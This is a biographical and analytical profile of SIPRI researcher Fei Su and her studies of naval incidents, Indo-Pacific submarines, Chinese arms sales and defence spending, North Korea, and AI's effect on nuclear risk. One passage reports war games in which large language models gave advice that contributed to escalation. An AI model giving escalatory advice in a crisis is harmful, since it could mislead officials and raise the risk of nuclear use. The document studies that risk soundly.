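# Fei Su: SIPRI researcher on East Asian security, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons

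## Education and career at SIPRI

Fei Su is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute in Sweden that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. She works in its China and Asia Security Programme. She studies East Asian security and, since about 2020, has also studied how artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear war more or less likely. Nearly all of her writing on AI is co-written.

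SIPRI has published most of Su's work on AI and nuclear weapons. In June 2020 she, Boulanin, Lora Saalman and two others published *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which examined what could follow if nuclear-armed states adopted AI. SIPRI lists four papers on AI and nuclear weapons from 2024 and 2025, and Su is the first-named author of two of them. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* appeared in March 2025. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a longer report she wrote with Wan and colleagues, appeared that October and asked what governments could realistically agree on. On 5 November 2026 SIPRI published *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI*, an essay by Saalman and Su on the summit that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had held in Washington that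 September.

Another scholar named Fei Su works on related subjects. This other Su is a political scientist with a doctorate from Ruhr University Bochum who writes on free trade agreements and the Belt and Road Initiative, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Fei Su Author* page. The published record of SIPRI's Su shows no doctorate. Her name in Chinese is 苏菲, as printed in SIPRI's Chinese edition of Raju and Su (2026), a paper on space security.

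### Education and posts

Su earned a bachelor's degree in Korean language and literature from Minzu University of China. She then lived and studied in Seoul for three years and took a master's degree at Seoul National University's Graduate School of Public Administration, where she concentrated on governance. Her dissertation, written in Korean, examined the effect of government size on corruption in China, according to SIPRI's staff page.

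Neither degree is in nuclear strategy or computing. She came to nuclear questions through her knowledge of a region and its languages, and the joint work relies heavily on that kind of knowledge. Su and Jingdong Yuan, then SIPRI colleagues, wrote two papers for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, that review what Chinese specialists write in Chinese about AI, other new technologies and nuclear weapons. In the October 2025 report, Su and colleagues cite Chinese academics and a retired officer of China's missile force from the original Chinese texts, which they translated themselves. Yuan and Saalman also work in Chinese, so the use of Chinese sources can't all be credited to Su.

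She joined SIPRI in March 2015 as a research assistant in Beijing. Her earliest biographical note, on the *Fei Su* page of 38 North, a website that publishes analysis on North Korea, gives her starting role as "Beijing-based representative" and places her in what was then the China and Global Security Programme. Her promotion to researcher is hard to date, but she has that title on the European Leadership Network's *Fei Su* page, which lists her papers of December 2022 and November 2023, so she had probably been promoted by then.

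SIPRI's publications and web pages differ on Su's current title. The author notes to the October 2025 report list her as a "Researcher", as did her staff page in March 2026. However, SIPRI's *Asia* page listed her as a "Senior Researcher" in December 2025, as did the web page for the 2020 report in March 2026. The most recent source, SIPRI's *China and Asia security* page, listed her as a Senior Researcher on 30 November 2026.

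Su's current title is "Senior Researcher". SIPRI most likely promoted her around the end of 2025 and did not update her staff biography, which is almost identical to the one on the European Leadership Network's site and so is probably a few years old. The promotion could also have come slightly before October 2025, since author notes often appear in print well after they are written.

### Research interests

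Su's biographical notes also show roughly how her subjects changed. The 38 North note, from her time as a research assistant, covers only Chinese foreign and security policy, "especially China's engagement with North Korea, South Korea and Japan", with nothing on technology.

The next version, used by both SIPRI and the European Leadership Network, is broader. It lists Su's field as regional security in East Asia, with a special interest in North Korea, Chinese foreign and security policy, and maritime security, followed by secondary interests in geo-economics (the use of trade and investment for strategic ends) and cybersecurity. The October 2025 note moves cybersecurity to the main list, adds "emerging technologies" there, and drops geo-economics.

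Su's biographical notes lag behind her publications, so they are a weak guide to when her research interests changed. She had co-written a report on AI and nuclear risk more than five years before her biography first mentioned "emerging technologies". Her European Leadership Network page gives the older list of interests alongside two papers on AI and nuclear risk. In March 2026, SIPRI's staff page was even further out of date. It listed her expertise as non-proliferation and sanctions, governance, the Korean Peninsula, international and regional security, and "connectivity", with no mention of AI.

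The notes do correctly show that Su continued her regional work after she added technology to it, and every version mentions North Korea and Chinese foreign policy. The two areas also inform each other. When Su and colleagues discuss how AI could make encounters at sea or attacks on satellites more dangerous, they cite earlier SIPRI studies that she co-wrote on naval incidents, undersea weapons, and cyber incidents involving missiles and satellites.

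### SIPRI and its China programme

SIPRI was founded in 1966. It provides data, analysis and recommendations to policymakers, researchers, the media and the public, using open sources that anyone can in principle obtain. A SIPRI author who describes how China or Russia might put AI into its nuclear forces therefore relies on official statements, military writing, expert interviews and workshops, and has no privileged access to the systems themselves.

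SIPRI's Governing Board takes no responsibility for the views in the institute's publications, so the recommendations in Su's papers are their authors' own. Governments fund some of the work. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the October 2025 report and related research and workshops. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded the 2026 space paper, in which Nivedita Raju and Su recommend that Britain and China discuss space security. The British funding helps to explain why a paper on Chinese views of space is addressed to the British government, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

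Su works in SIPRI's China and Asia Security Programme, which combines primary research and fieldwork with dialogue meetings with Chinese and other Asian counterparts. SIPRI describes China as indispensable on issues from climate change to nuclear non-proliferation, but also as a state whose policies challenge the international order that followed the Second World War. The programme has three research themes: international political economy and geoeconomics; development aid, peacebuilding and the Global South; and foreign, defence and strategic policy.

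Most of Su's work fits SIPRI's theme of foreign, defence and strategic policy. Researchers working on this theme study what drives Chinese defence policy, how China deals with other powers and how it acts at sea, including what SIPRI's page on the theme calls "grey-zone operations", meaning pressure that stops short of armed conflict.

The programme is small. At the end of November 2026 SIPRI listed two researchers for it, one of whom, Jiayi Zhou, belongs to a different programme. SIPRI's *Asia* page from the same week also lists an associate fellow and an intern. This partly explains why Su's papers on AI have so many authors from elsewhere in the institute. Military AI has its own programme, and specialists in nuclear weapons work in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, which covers arms control, disarmament, the security of nuclear materials and risk reduction, according to SIPRI's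 *Weapons of mass destruction* page.

### Main co-authors

Vincent Boulanin, listed first among the 2020 report's authors, directs that AI programme, the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. He joined SIPRI in 2014 and, according to his SIPRI page, has written extensively on autonomy in weapon systems and briefed the United Nations Security Council on emerging technologies.

Lora Saalman has worked with Su on AI the longest, from the 2020 report to the November 2026 essay. She is an Associate Senior Fellow at SIPRI and a former director of its China and Global Security Programme, and she studies Chinese cyber, nuclear and advanced conventional weapons. She was also the first American to earn a doctorate from the international relations department of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to SIPRI's *Dr Lora Saalman* page.

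Jingdong Yuan, Su's co-author on the European Leadership Network papers, specialises in Chinese foreign policy, Indo-Pacific security and nuclear arms control. Older biographies list Yuan as director of the China and Asia Security Programme, a post Yuan still held in December 2025. By June 2026 Yuan had left that post and become an Associated Senior Research Fellow at the Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP) in Stockholm, according to ISDP's *Jingdong Yuan* page. Yuan is still affiliated with SIPRI as an Associate Senior Fellow.

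Wilfred Wan and Vladislav Chernavskikh, who wrote both 2025 papers with Su, work in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. Wan is its director, as of December 2025 (Wan, 2025, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*), and works on reducing nuclear risk and verifying disarmament. According to SIPRI, Chernavskikh is a research assistant in the programme and previously worked on non-proliferation at the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow.

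The October 2025 report had two authors who specialise in China and two who specialise in nuclear weapons. Su is listed first, but the contents page does not credit individual chapters, and outsiders have no good way to tell which arguments began with her.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

Su and her co-authors write for people who already know the vocabulary of nuclear deterrence. Four of their terms need explaining.

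Most of this research is about protecting strategic stability. Su and colleagues define it as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first ("crisis stability") and to build up a nuclear force ("arms race stability"). The definition is Edward Warner's, by way of a 2013 essay by James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar. The same step can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken the other. A state that adds missiles so that no surprise attack could destroy them all may feel less pressure to fire early in a crisis, but may also prompt its rival to build more.

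Governments have not agreed on this or any other definition of strategic stability. In SIPRI's *Seeking Stability in Outer Space* (2026), Raju and Su note that neither China nor Britain defines the term in its policies. They find two schools among Chinese experts, one that treats strategic stability as the product of many factors, of which nuclear weapons are only one, and another that uses the narrow sense of weak incentives for nuclear attack and arms racing, which is close to the definition in the October 2025 report. Diplomats can therefore agree that AI threatens "strategic stability" while having quite different problems in mind.

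**Second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. To help their weapons survive such an attack, states put missiles on submarines and on trucks that can move and hide. This capability is especially important to a state like China, which has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on being able to retaliate. If such a state begins to doubt that its forces would survive, most of its possible responses are bad for stability. It can build more weapons, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. In the worst case, it may be tempted to strike first.

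Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems that warn leaders of an attack, support their decisions and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. A state that plans to launch on warning relies on these systems to be right within minutes. Su and colleagues stress that NC3 is opaque and differs greatly between countries, as does the meaning of the term. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making, and directing and managing forces. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 could therefore cover much more in the United States than in China.

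**Confidence-building measures** are steps that lower the risk of one state misreading another's actions, usually without limiting weapons. The best-known example is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Others are advance notifications and codes of conduct, such as the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea of 2014, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

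## Studies of incidents, military spending and North Korea

Su's studies of East Asian security rely mostly on public records, such as press reports of encounters at sea, government budgets, and the accounts that Chinese arms companies publish for investors. All of these have gaps, and much of the work is deciding how far to trust inferences about what is missing.

### Encounters at sea

Rival navies often follow each other closely, and a collision could start a crisis. In *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) asked whether the agreements meant to prevent this are still adequate. They drew on press reports, official statements, earlier research and an online workshop in September 2022. According to SIPRI (2022), the workshop brought together more than 20 experts from China, Europe, Japan, South East Asia and the United States.

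They define a naval incident as an event in a naval ship's operations that endangers the ship, people or the environment, or would do so if left uncorrected. Acts intended to cause harm don't count. The definition comes from civilian marine safety, and it fits some of their cases poorly.

In one of these cases, in February 2022, Chinese warships were sailing through the Arafura Sea, inside Australia's exclusive economic zone, where Australia controls resources such as fish and oil. An Australian surveillance plane watched them and dropped a sonobuoy, a portable sonar device, but stayed at least 4 km away. Australia then said publicly that the ships had aimed a laser at the plane and threatened it. China's foreign ministry called this "false and malicious", and a defence ministry spokesperson called dropping the sonobuoy "provocative and dangerous". Yet both governments accepted that the warships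 were legally entitled to be there.

Anthony and colleagues use the case to argue that publicity can turn a manageable encounter into a political dispute. Under their definition, the case counts as an "incident" only if someone aimed a laser to do harm, and the two governments disagreed about whether anyone had.

They recommend that governments publish a statement within 12 hours of an incident while political contacts on both sides talk privately. They argue that a government that stays silent lets the other side shape the story, but publishing so quickly is in tension with their warning about publicity. In the Arafura case, faster statements might only have started the same quarrel sooner, so the private contacts look more useful.

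The oldest agreement they examine is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea. Senior naval officers from both sides meet under it to discuss safety and leave political disputes aside. Russia now has similar agreements with 12 NATO members, and it updated its agreement with Britain in 2021 despite poor relations.

The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is weaker. Nobody measures compliance with it, and by March 2023 China and the South East Asian states had held only one exercise based on it. It also leaves out coastguards, which are involved in many confrontations in the South China Sea. Singapore proposed including them in 2016, but China resisted. Hotlines between China and South East Asian foreign ministries have existed since 2016 but have reportedly played no major role in any incident.

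Anthony and colleagues call their assessment preliminary, and they did not count incidents themselves. Failures are also easier to see in their evidence than successes, because the media rarely report a radio call that prevents a collision.

They also discuss false signals. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system, which has no built-in protection against faked messages. In June 2021 false signals showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian-occupied naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, while both ships were in another port. A state could cite such a track as proof of trespass. However, Anthony and colleagues give no case in which a faked signal caused a collision, and most of the 46 maritime cyber incidents in a survey they cite, covering 2010 to 2020, affected systems on land.

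Six months later, Su returned to cyber risks in *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe* (Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal, 2023), which SIPRI (2026) cited in its work on how conflicts escalate.

### Submarines and the aircraft that hunt them

In *Navigating Security Dilemmas in Indo-Pacific Waters*, Erästö, Su and Wan (2024) asked why states in the region are investing in submarines and anti-submarine forces, and how these investments could lead to a wider or even nuclear war. They compared official strategies, counted forces, reviewed past incidents and held two meetings with experts. The Australian Department of Defence funded the project.

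These are some of their counts for 2024:

| | Diesel-electric attack submarines | Nuclear-powered attack submarines | Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines | Anti-submarine aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| North Korea | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 20 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| United States | 0 | 38 | 8 | 108 |

Most of the American figures are estimates that assume 75% of US forces are in the Indo-Pacific. The counts also don't reflect large differences in quality. North Korea has as many diesel-electric submarines as South Korea, but the design of North Korea's dates from the late 1950s.

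China's six missile submarines are part of its second-strike capability. They are noisier than American or Russian ones, and to reach the open Pacific from their base on Hainan Island they must pass through narrow straits near American allies. Aircraft that can find them therefore threaten that capability. The same aircraft hunt ordinary attack submarines, which China could use to cut off supplies to Taiwan. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing could misread a hunt for its attack submarines as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent. Erästö and colleagues call this "nuclear–conventional entanglement".

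Their incident data build on Strating (2023), who counted 21 encounters between militaries in the region from 2010 to 2022 and 59 involving coastguards, fishing boats or other non-military vessels. Erästö and colleagues added seven military encounters from 2023 and early 2024, mostly from press reports. A quarter of the 28 involved anti-submarine aircraft or helicopters, and four involved the P-8 Poseidon, the most capable aircraft of this kind. In May 2022, for example, China intercepted an Australian P-8 over the South China Sea and released chaff (material used to confuse radar), some of which went into the plane's engine.

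Erästö and colleagues infer that China's worries about its submarines drive at least some of these encounters. That is plausible, but only seven encounters, a quarter of the total, involved anti-submarine aircraft. The researchers concede that the motive is harder to show for the five encounters between surface ships, because such ships have many uses. China has also said little about why it objects to Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines, so they rely partly on a Russian institute's account of how those submarines could threaten Russian ones.

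The data also can't show how fast encounters are increasing, because the counts of 21 in 13 years and then seven in well under two years come from different searches.

A deeper limit is that the report openly assumes, but doesn't test, a "security dilemma", in which each state arms to defend itself and its rivals take this as preparation for attack. If one side wants to change the status quo by force, reassuring it will help much less than Erästö and colleagues hope.

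Their recommendations include a naval hotline between China and the United States, shared notice of military exercises and a code of conduct for submarines, which Singapore's navy chief had already proposed. They also suggest using less capable aircraft than the P-8 for reconnaissance flights over the coastal waters where Chinese missile submarines operate. This would address China's concern most directly, but Washington would be unlikely to agree, because the P-8's purpose is to find submarines. Su's space paper with Raju, which SIPRI published in February 2026, also relies on dialogue.

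### Estimating Chinese arms sales

Su's first work on military finance was *Estimating the Arms Sales of Chinese Companies* (Tian and Su 2020), written with Nan Tian, a SIPRI economist who studies military spending. SIPRI ranks the world's 100 largest arms companies every year. Until 2020 it left out Chinese companies because nobody could reliably estimate their sales, which Tian and Su tried to do in this paper.

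China's large arms companies are state-owned and also make civilian goods. They don't publish their arms sales, but they do publish their total and civilian sales in documents such as bond prospectuses, audits and credit rating reports. The remaining sales usually appear under "other", which NORINCO, a maker of armoured vehicles and artillery, says contains confidential information. Tian and Su count these remaining sales as arms sales, so if a company reports total sales of 100 billion yuan and civilian sales of 70 billion yuan, they estimate its arms sales at 30 billion yuan.

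This was harder for the aircraft maker AVIC, which publishes the least detail of the companies Tian and Su assessed. About 35% of its revenue came from services and other business, which they treated as civilian. The rest was split roughly equally between whole aircraft and other products. AVIC did not divide its aircraft sales into military and civilian, so Tian and Su relied on a 2018 credit rating report, which said that most were military and that AVIC hoped to raise the civilian share to 5% by 2020. They estimated AVIC's 2017 arms sales at $20.1 billion, which would have made it the world's sixth-largest arms producer, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre.

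Tian and Su looked at seven Chinese companies and found usable data for four. The four sold an estimated $54.1 billion of arms in 2017, compared with $37.7 billion for ten Russian companies, according to *China Surpasses Russia as World's No. 2 Arms Producer* (The Moscow Times, 2020). American companies sold $226.6 billion. Tian and Su concluded that China was probably the world's second-largest arms producer.

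I would trust that ranking more than the dollar figure.

The three companies without usable data were the main missile maker and the two big shipbuilders, and adding them could only have raised China's total. The estimate for the other four would have to be more than 40% too high for Russia to rank above China. The dollar figure is less certain than the ranking, because it leaves out the three companies and may include confidential sales that aren't arms.

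### Estimating China's military budget

China's published annual defence budget leaves out some military spending. SIPRI had long corrected for this with a method from 1999. Tian and Su revised that method in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021), using public sources in Chinese and English.

Both methods start from the official budget and add what it omits. Where a figure for the current year is missing, SIPRI estimates it from earlier ones. For 2015, for example, SIPRI began with a central defence budget of 887 billion yuan. It then added 23 billion yuan for local government defence spending, assuming that this had changed in line with the central budget. It added another 156 billion yuan for the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. To get this figure, SIPRI worked out the force's usual share of the public security budget from earlier years' spending and applied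 that share to the newly announced total.

Tian and Su estimated China's 2019 military spending at 1,660 billion yuan ($240 billion), compared with an official budget of about 1,200 billion yuan. *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (Modern Diplomacy, 2021) lists five items that make up the difference: the armed police, the coast guard, payments to demobilised and retired personnel, extra research and testing, and extra construction. Together they came to 448 billion yuan, or 27% of the estimate.

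The new estimate was 142 billion yuan lower than the old method's figure for the same year, but this doesn't mean that China had cut its spending. Part of the difference may come from subsidies to arms companies, which SIPRI stopped counting because it had no accurate data on them.

Other costs may be missing too. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* lists parts of the space programme and the provincial costs of running bases among the items outside the official figures. Tian and Su say that limited transparency about specific categories remains a problem. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, describes SIPRI's approach as "top-down" because it starts from a reported total and adjusts for assumed omissions. Such a method gives little information about which weapons the money buys.

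In *Ten-year review of China's defence budget*, Su and Xiao Liang (2023) used SIPRI's estimates to examine what drives the spending. They estimated that China spent $292 billion on its military in 2022, 13% of the world total and 33% more than the official budget. The review appeared on the website 9DASHLINE, and South Asian Voices carries an article by Su with the same title and opening.

China's military spending had risen by 63% since 2013, under Xi Jinping. It rose by 122% between 1993 and 2002 under Jiang Zemin, and by 152% between 2003 and 2012 under Hu Jintao. During Xi's decade, spending stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% of GDP. Su and Liang conclude that spending has followed economic growth and the long-running effort to modernise the armed forces, largely regardless of international tensions.

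The steady share of GDP is good evidence that Xi didn't put the economy on a war footing, but weaker evidence that tensions don't affect spending. Su and Liang list American alliances and the disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea among the reasons for the growth, and modernisation is partly a response to those. An estimate based on official budgets would also miss any increase that China hid well. Even a constant share of a fast-growing economy pays for a much larger military, and China's neighbours react to that. India's spending rose by 47% between 2013 and 2022, and Japan planned to reach 2% of GDP by 2027.

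### North Korea

Su and Liang suggest that South Korea pays less attention to China's military budget than India or Japan do because North Korea is the more pressing threat. Su has long been interested in North Korea, which the 2024 submarine report also covers at length.

For that report, Erästö and colleagues drew on North Korean state media, South Korean policy documents and outside experts. They did some of the translations from Korean themselves, and Su probably did this work. These translations include a January 2024 speech in which Kim Jong Un said that a violation of North Korean territory by "even 0.001 millimetre" would count as a provocation of war. That month North Korea also held live-fire artillery drills near the two countries' disputed sea boundary, apparently in response to South Korea's partial suspension of a 2018 agreement to reduce tensions.

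The main danger they describe comes from both sides planning to strike first. South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles before launch with conventional weapons, some of them on submarines. North Korea fears losing its nuclear forces this way and says it has put nuclear weapons on submarines to help them survive.

Erästö and colleagues then describe how a conventional war could turn nuclear. In their scenario, North Korea is close to defeat and carries out a limited nuclear strike to make its enemies stop. South Korea and the United States respond by trying to destroy North Korea's remaining nuclear weapons. North Korea expects to lose them within hours and fires them all. Its submarines are supposed to prevent this by surviving an attack, but they are old, and the United States and its allies could probably find them.

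The evidence for the steps in this scenario is uneven. Both sides' doctrines of pre-emption are public. North Korea's capability is much less certain, and many experts doubt that its "tactical nuclear submarine" works. State media reports are good evidence of what Pyongyang wants its enemies to believe, but they reveal little about what its leaders would do in a war they were losing.

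## How AI could raise nuclear risk: evidence from expert writing

Expert writing is good evidence of what people fear about AI in nuclear forces, but much weaker evidence of what governments have built.

### The 2020 report

Su's work on this subject goes back to the June 2020 report that she wrote with Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov and Moa Peldán Carlsson. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the two-year project behind it. SIPRI held workshops and other events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul, and published three volumes of essays by experts from several regions. Su and her co-authors drew on these events and essays, and also surveyed the military modernisation plans of every nuclear-armed state except Israel.

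They had no doubt that advances in machine learning and autonomy would affect nuclear forces, but they expected adoption to be "slow and steady". The effect on strategic stability, good or bad, would depend on which states adopted which technologies. If a dominant power used AI to strengthen its nuclear forces, a weaker rival's deterrent might lose credibility. If the weaker state used AI to catch up, each side would be more vulnerable to the other, which could make the relationship more stable. The effects are even harder to work out among three or more nuclear powers.

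AI could also do harm before anyone deployed it. A state might see a rival investing in AI, even for purposes unrelated to nuclear weapons, and conclude that its own second-strike capability would be at risk in ten years. It might then build more weapons or put its forces on higher alert. This argument is difficult to test because the harm would come from fear of future capabilities, so it could occur without AI in any state's nuclear forces.

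Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much as AI, and they described their assessment of AI's net effect as informed speculation.

Their account of the technology describes the AI of the 2010s and is now out of date. Their list of abbreviations includes "deep belief network" and "generative adversarial network" but not "large language model", the kind of system behind today's chatbots. By October 2025, language models were among Su and her co-authors' main worries about AI advice in a crisis. The 2020 argument about fear has aged better because it doesn't depend on any particular technique.

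### What Chinese specialists write

In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Su and Yuan tried to show what Chinese specialists were telling each other. The European Leadership Network commissioned the survey, along with similar ones on Britain, France and Russia. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project.

Su and Yuan collected official documents and Chinese-language articles from open sources and sorted them by theme. For each point they translated one or more passages and usually printed the Chinese next to the English, so readers of Chinese can check the translation. They don't give search terms or rules for choosing texts, and they call their review "not exhaustive". The passages show that someone in China made each argument in print, but not how many others agree.

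These writers expect AI to help mostly with speed and information. It could process data faster, give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, speed up decisions and run war games. In nuclear forces, it could identify an attack sooner and protect command networks against cyberattacks. Three authors in a missile journal also discussed more autonomous launchers, which they thought were technically achievable. They saw the obstacles as reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the armed forces would trust the launchers.

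The fears include errors that nobody can predict or explain, data corrupted by an enemy, and the spread of the technology to terrorists. One author warned that people would find it hard to intervene when an "intelligent" early-warning system raised a false alarm. Experts list shorter decision times as both a benefit and a risk, because a commander who can act sooner also has less time to notice a mistake.

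Chinese experts disagree most about how AI would affect second-strike capability. In a 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI would be dangerous even if it only weakened confidence in retaliation, because leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first or to build more dangerous weapons. Other authors doubt that AI will have much effect on nuclear deterrence in the foreseeable future. They argue that finding another major power's weapons is harder in practice than in theory, and that enough would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return.

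The main question is how much doubt a nuclear-armed state can tolerate. The sceptics mostly focus on how many weapons would survive an attack, while Chen and Zhu focus on what a frightened leader would believe about that number. Both could be right, in which case China's forces would be safe but its leaders might still act as if they weren't.

Su and Yuan conclude that Chinese experts are confident overall that strategic stability can last. The experts point out that military uses of AI in this area are still limited, and that nuclear powers protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping spares. But Su and Yuan also describe the same experts as divided and don't count the texts on each side, so readers can't tell how widespread this confidence is.

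They make five recommendations:

- China should discuss AI risks, and its own intentions and doctrine, with other major military powers.
- It should spell out which uses of AI in nuclear command and control are acceptable.
- Technology companies and arms makers should join the discussion.
- Young engineers need training in ethics, and policymakers need training in the technology.
- The nuclear powers should negotiate rules, perhaps including bans, so that political leaders keep the final decision. Su and Yuan suggest the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as a place to start.

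The second recommendation follows most directly from their evidence. Chinese experts broadly agree that AI should only assist humans, who should make the decisions, but the survey found no benchmark for judging when that assistance has gone too far.

### Later work on China

Two papers from 2026 revisit this material. In the sole-authored *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) finds many of the same fears. She also shows that Chen and Zhu were less pessimistic than the passage above suggests. In the same 2018 report, they argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about rivals they distrust, and that a state could offset some of the danger by strengthening its missile silos. A Dalian Maritime University academic made a similar case in 2022, adding that AI could make arms control agreements easier to check. A few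 quotations are therefore not enough to sort Chinese experts into optimists and pessimists.

In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) again reports general confidence that strategic stability can last. This only weakly confirms the 2023 finding, because Yuan co-wrote the earlier survey, repeats parts of it almost word for word and relies on several of the same Chinese texts. The brief's newer sources express more concern. Yuan cites a 2025 article by two Chinese scholars to support the view that American AI-enabled surveillance could find China's land and sea launch sites and upset the nuclear balance.

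### What expert writing can reveal about policy

Published expert writing shows which problems Chinese specialists take seriously and which foreign programmes they follow. It can also help foreign officials learn, before talks, which terms and arguments their counterparts already know.

It is much weaker evidence of Chinese policy. Su and Yuan found that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command concentrates on China's competitors, especially the United States. Two analysts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, based their list of nuclear uses for AI on a 2019 English-language article. Saalman also notes that Chinese academics draw on Western writing, though she thinks such writing still affects what China's own researchers pursue or try to counter. Fears in Chinese journals that seem familiar to Western readers may therefore have come from Western writing.

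Official wording can also change without a change in expert opinion. In 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but in November 2025 it returned to a vaguer phrase about "relevant weapon systems". Yuan found that Chinese analysts were still stressing human intervention in nuclear command in 2026.

The biggest gap is in what China has deployed. Yuan says that public information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. Su and Yuan tried to fill this gap in one place by treating a reshuffle of the leadership of China's missile force as a sign that Beijing judges AI risks more on political than on technical grounds. This evidence is thin, because a government can replace generals for many reasons.

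### False alarms, missed attacks and automation bias

In chapter 2 of the October 2025 report, Su and colleagues widen the evidence to all nuclear-armed states and describe three ways AI could lead to nuclear use. One is through NC3, where AI could help detect attacks, choose targets and advise leaders. Detecting an attack sooner might give leaders more time to think.

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that isn't happening or by missing one that is. Making a system more sensitive usually reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A state that fears a stealthy, precise strike has a strong reason to accept more false alarms, and Su and colleagues expect this fear to push states towards wider and faster use of AI.

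Their main historical example is from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system wrongly indicated incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. Oko was not AI in the modern sense, so the case is evidence about immature automation. It is also a single case in which the human happened to be right.

Users of modern AI often can't tell why it reached a conclusion, and an enemy could tamper with its training data. There have also been very few nuclear crises for it to learn from. Su and colleagues overstate the effect of this shortage when they say it compels reliance on large language models, since a state could use simulations instead or not use AI for that task at all.

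Their warning that language models might give bad advice in a crisis is better supported. They cite several studies and war games in which such models contributed to escalation. But the best known of these came out in 2024, and models have changed too much since then for it to establish how current ones would behave.

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, is the hardest problem to solve with a promise of human control. An official who is free to reject an AI recommendation might still never do so. Su and colleagues warn that, over time, officials may mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgement.

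Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer explain how this could happen in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI about AI outside nuclear weapon systems. They distinguish software that organises information, software that predicts events and software that recommends actions. Even the first kind can push a leader towards escalation through its layout or choice of words. Understanding how the software works may not help much, because a user may have too much data and too little time to check it. Armed forces have long had this problem with automated systems, and Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a study of the American Patriot air defence system.

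They also argue that AI is good at solving puzzles but poor at judging intentions, which matter greatly in a nuclear crisis. That judgement was about the AI of mid-2025 and may not hold for later systems. The argument about automation bias would still apply to better AI. People will check a system less if it is nearly always right, so its rare mistakes could be more dangerous.

### Second-strike fears and launch on warning

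Su and colleagues also describe a risk from AI that helps one state find another's missiles and submarines. Such AI can undermine the other state's confidence in its second-strike capability and push it towards launching on warning.

Even the United States has such worries. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on how AI, better sensors and other technologies could expose American missile submarines. However, its author was arguing for a new road-mobile missile, which gave them a reason to stress the threat. In Britain, a House of Lords committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike capability.

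In the same June 2025 SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that large and varied arsenals will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would still have to destroy submarines at sea, fields of silos and many airbases. Smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. This supports the Chinese sceptics on the largest arsenals. But Chernavskikh and Palayer also think worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up, so such worry seems to affect policy even where the weapons are fairly safe.

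Launch on warning saves missiles from destruction by firing them before the enemy's warheads land, but it also means a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

The United States keeps this option, and outside analysts say Russia does too. American officials tend to call it "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors would have to confirm the attack. Su and colleagues consider the term misleading because the American missiles would still launch before any enemy warhead exploded.

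The evidence on China is less clear. American officials point to its new missile silos, among other things, as signs that it may be moving towards launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. He was well placed to know, but his public statement may also have been meant to deter. In India's case, some analysts point to missiles stored in sealed canisters, which allow crews to attach the warheads in advance.

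If these signs are right, they weaken an argument in the June 2025 paper. Chernavskikh and Palayer wrote that China and India typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, so both would take longer to launch and run less risk from a mistaken AI assessment.

The link between AI and launch on warning is still mostly a forecast. Launching on warning requires very good early-warning systems, and Su and colleagues write that AI "has not yet been directly associated with these efforts", though many nuclear-armed states have explored using it in early warning.

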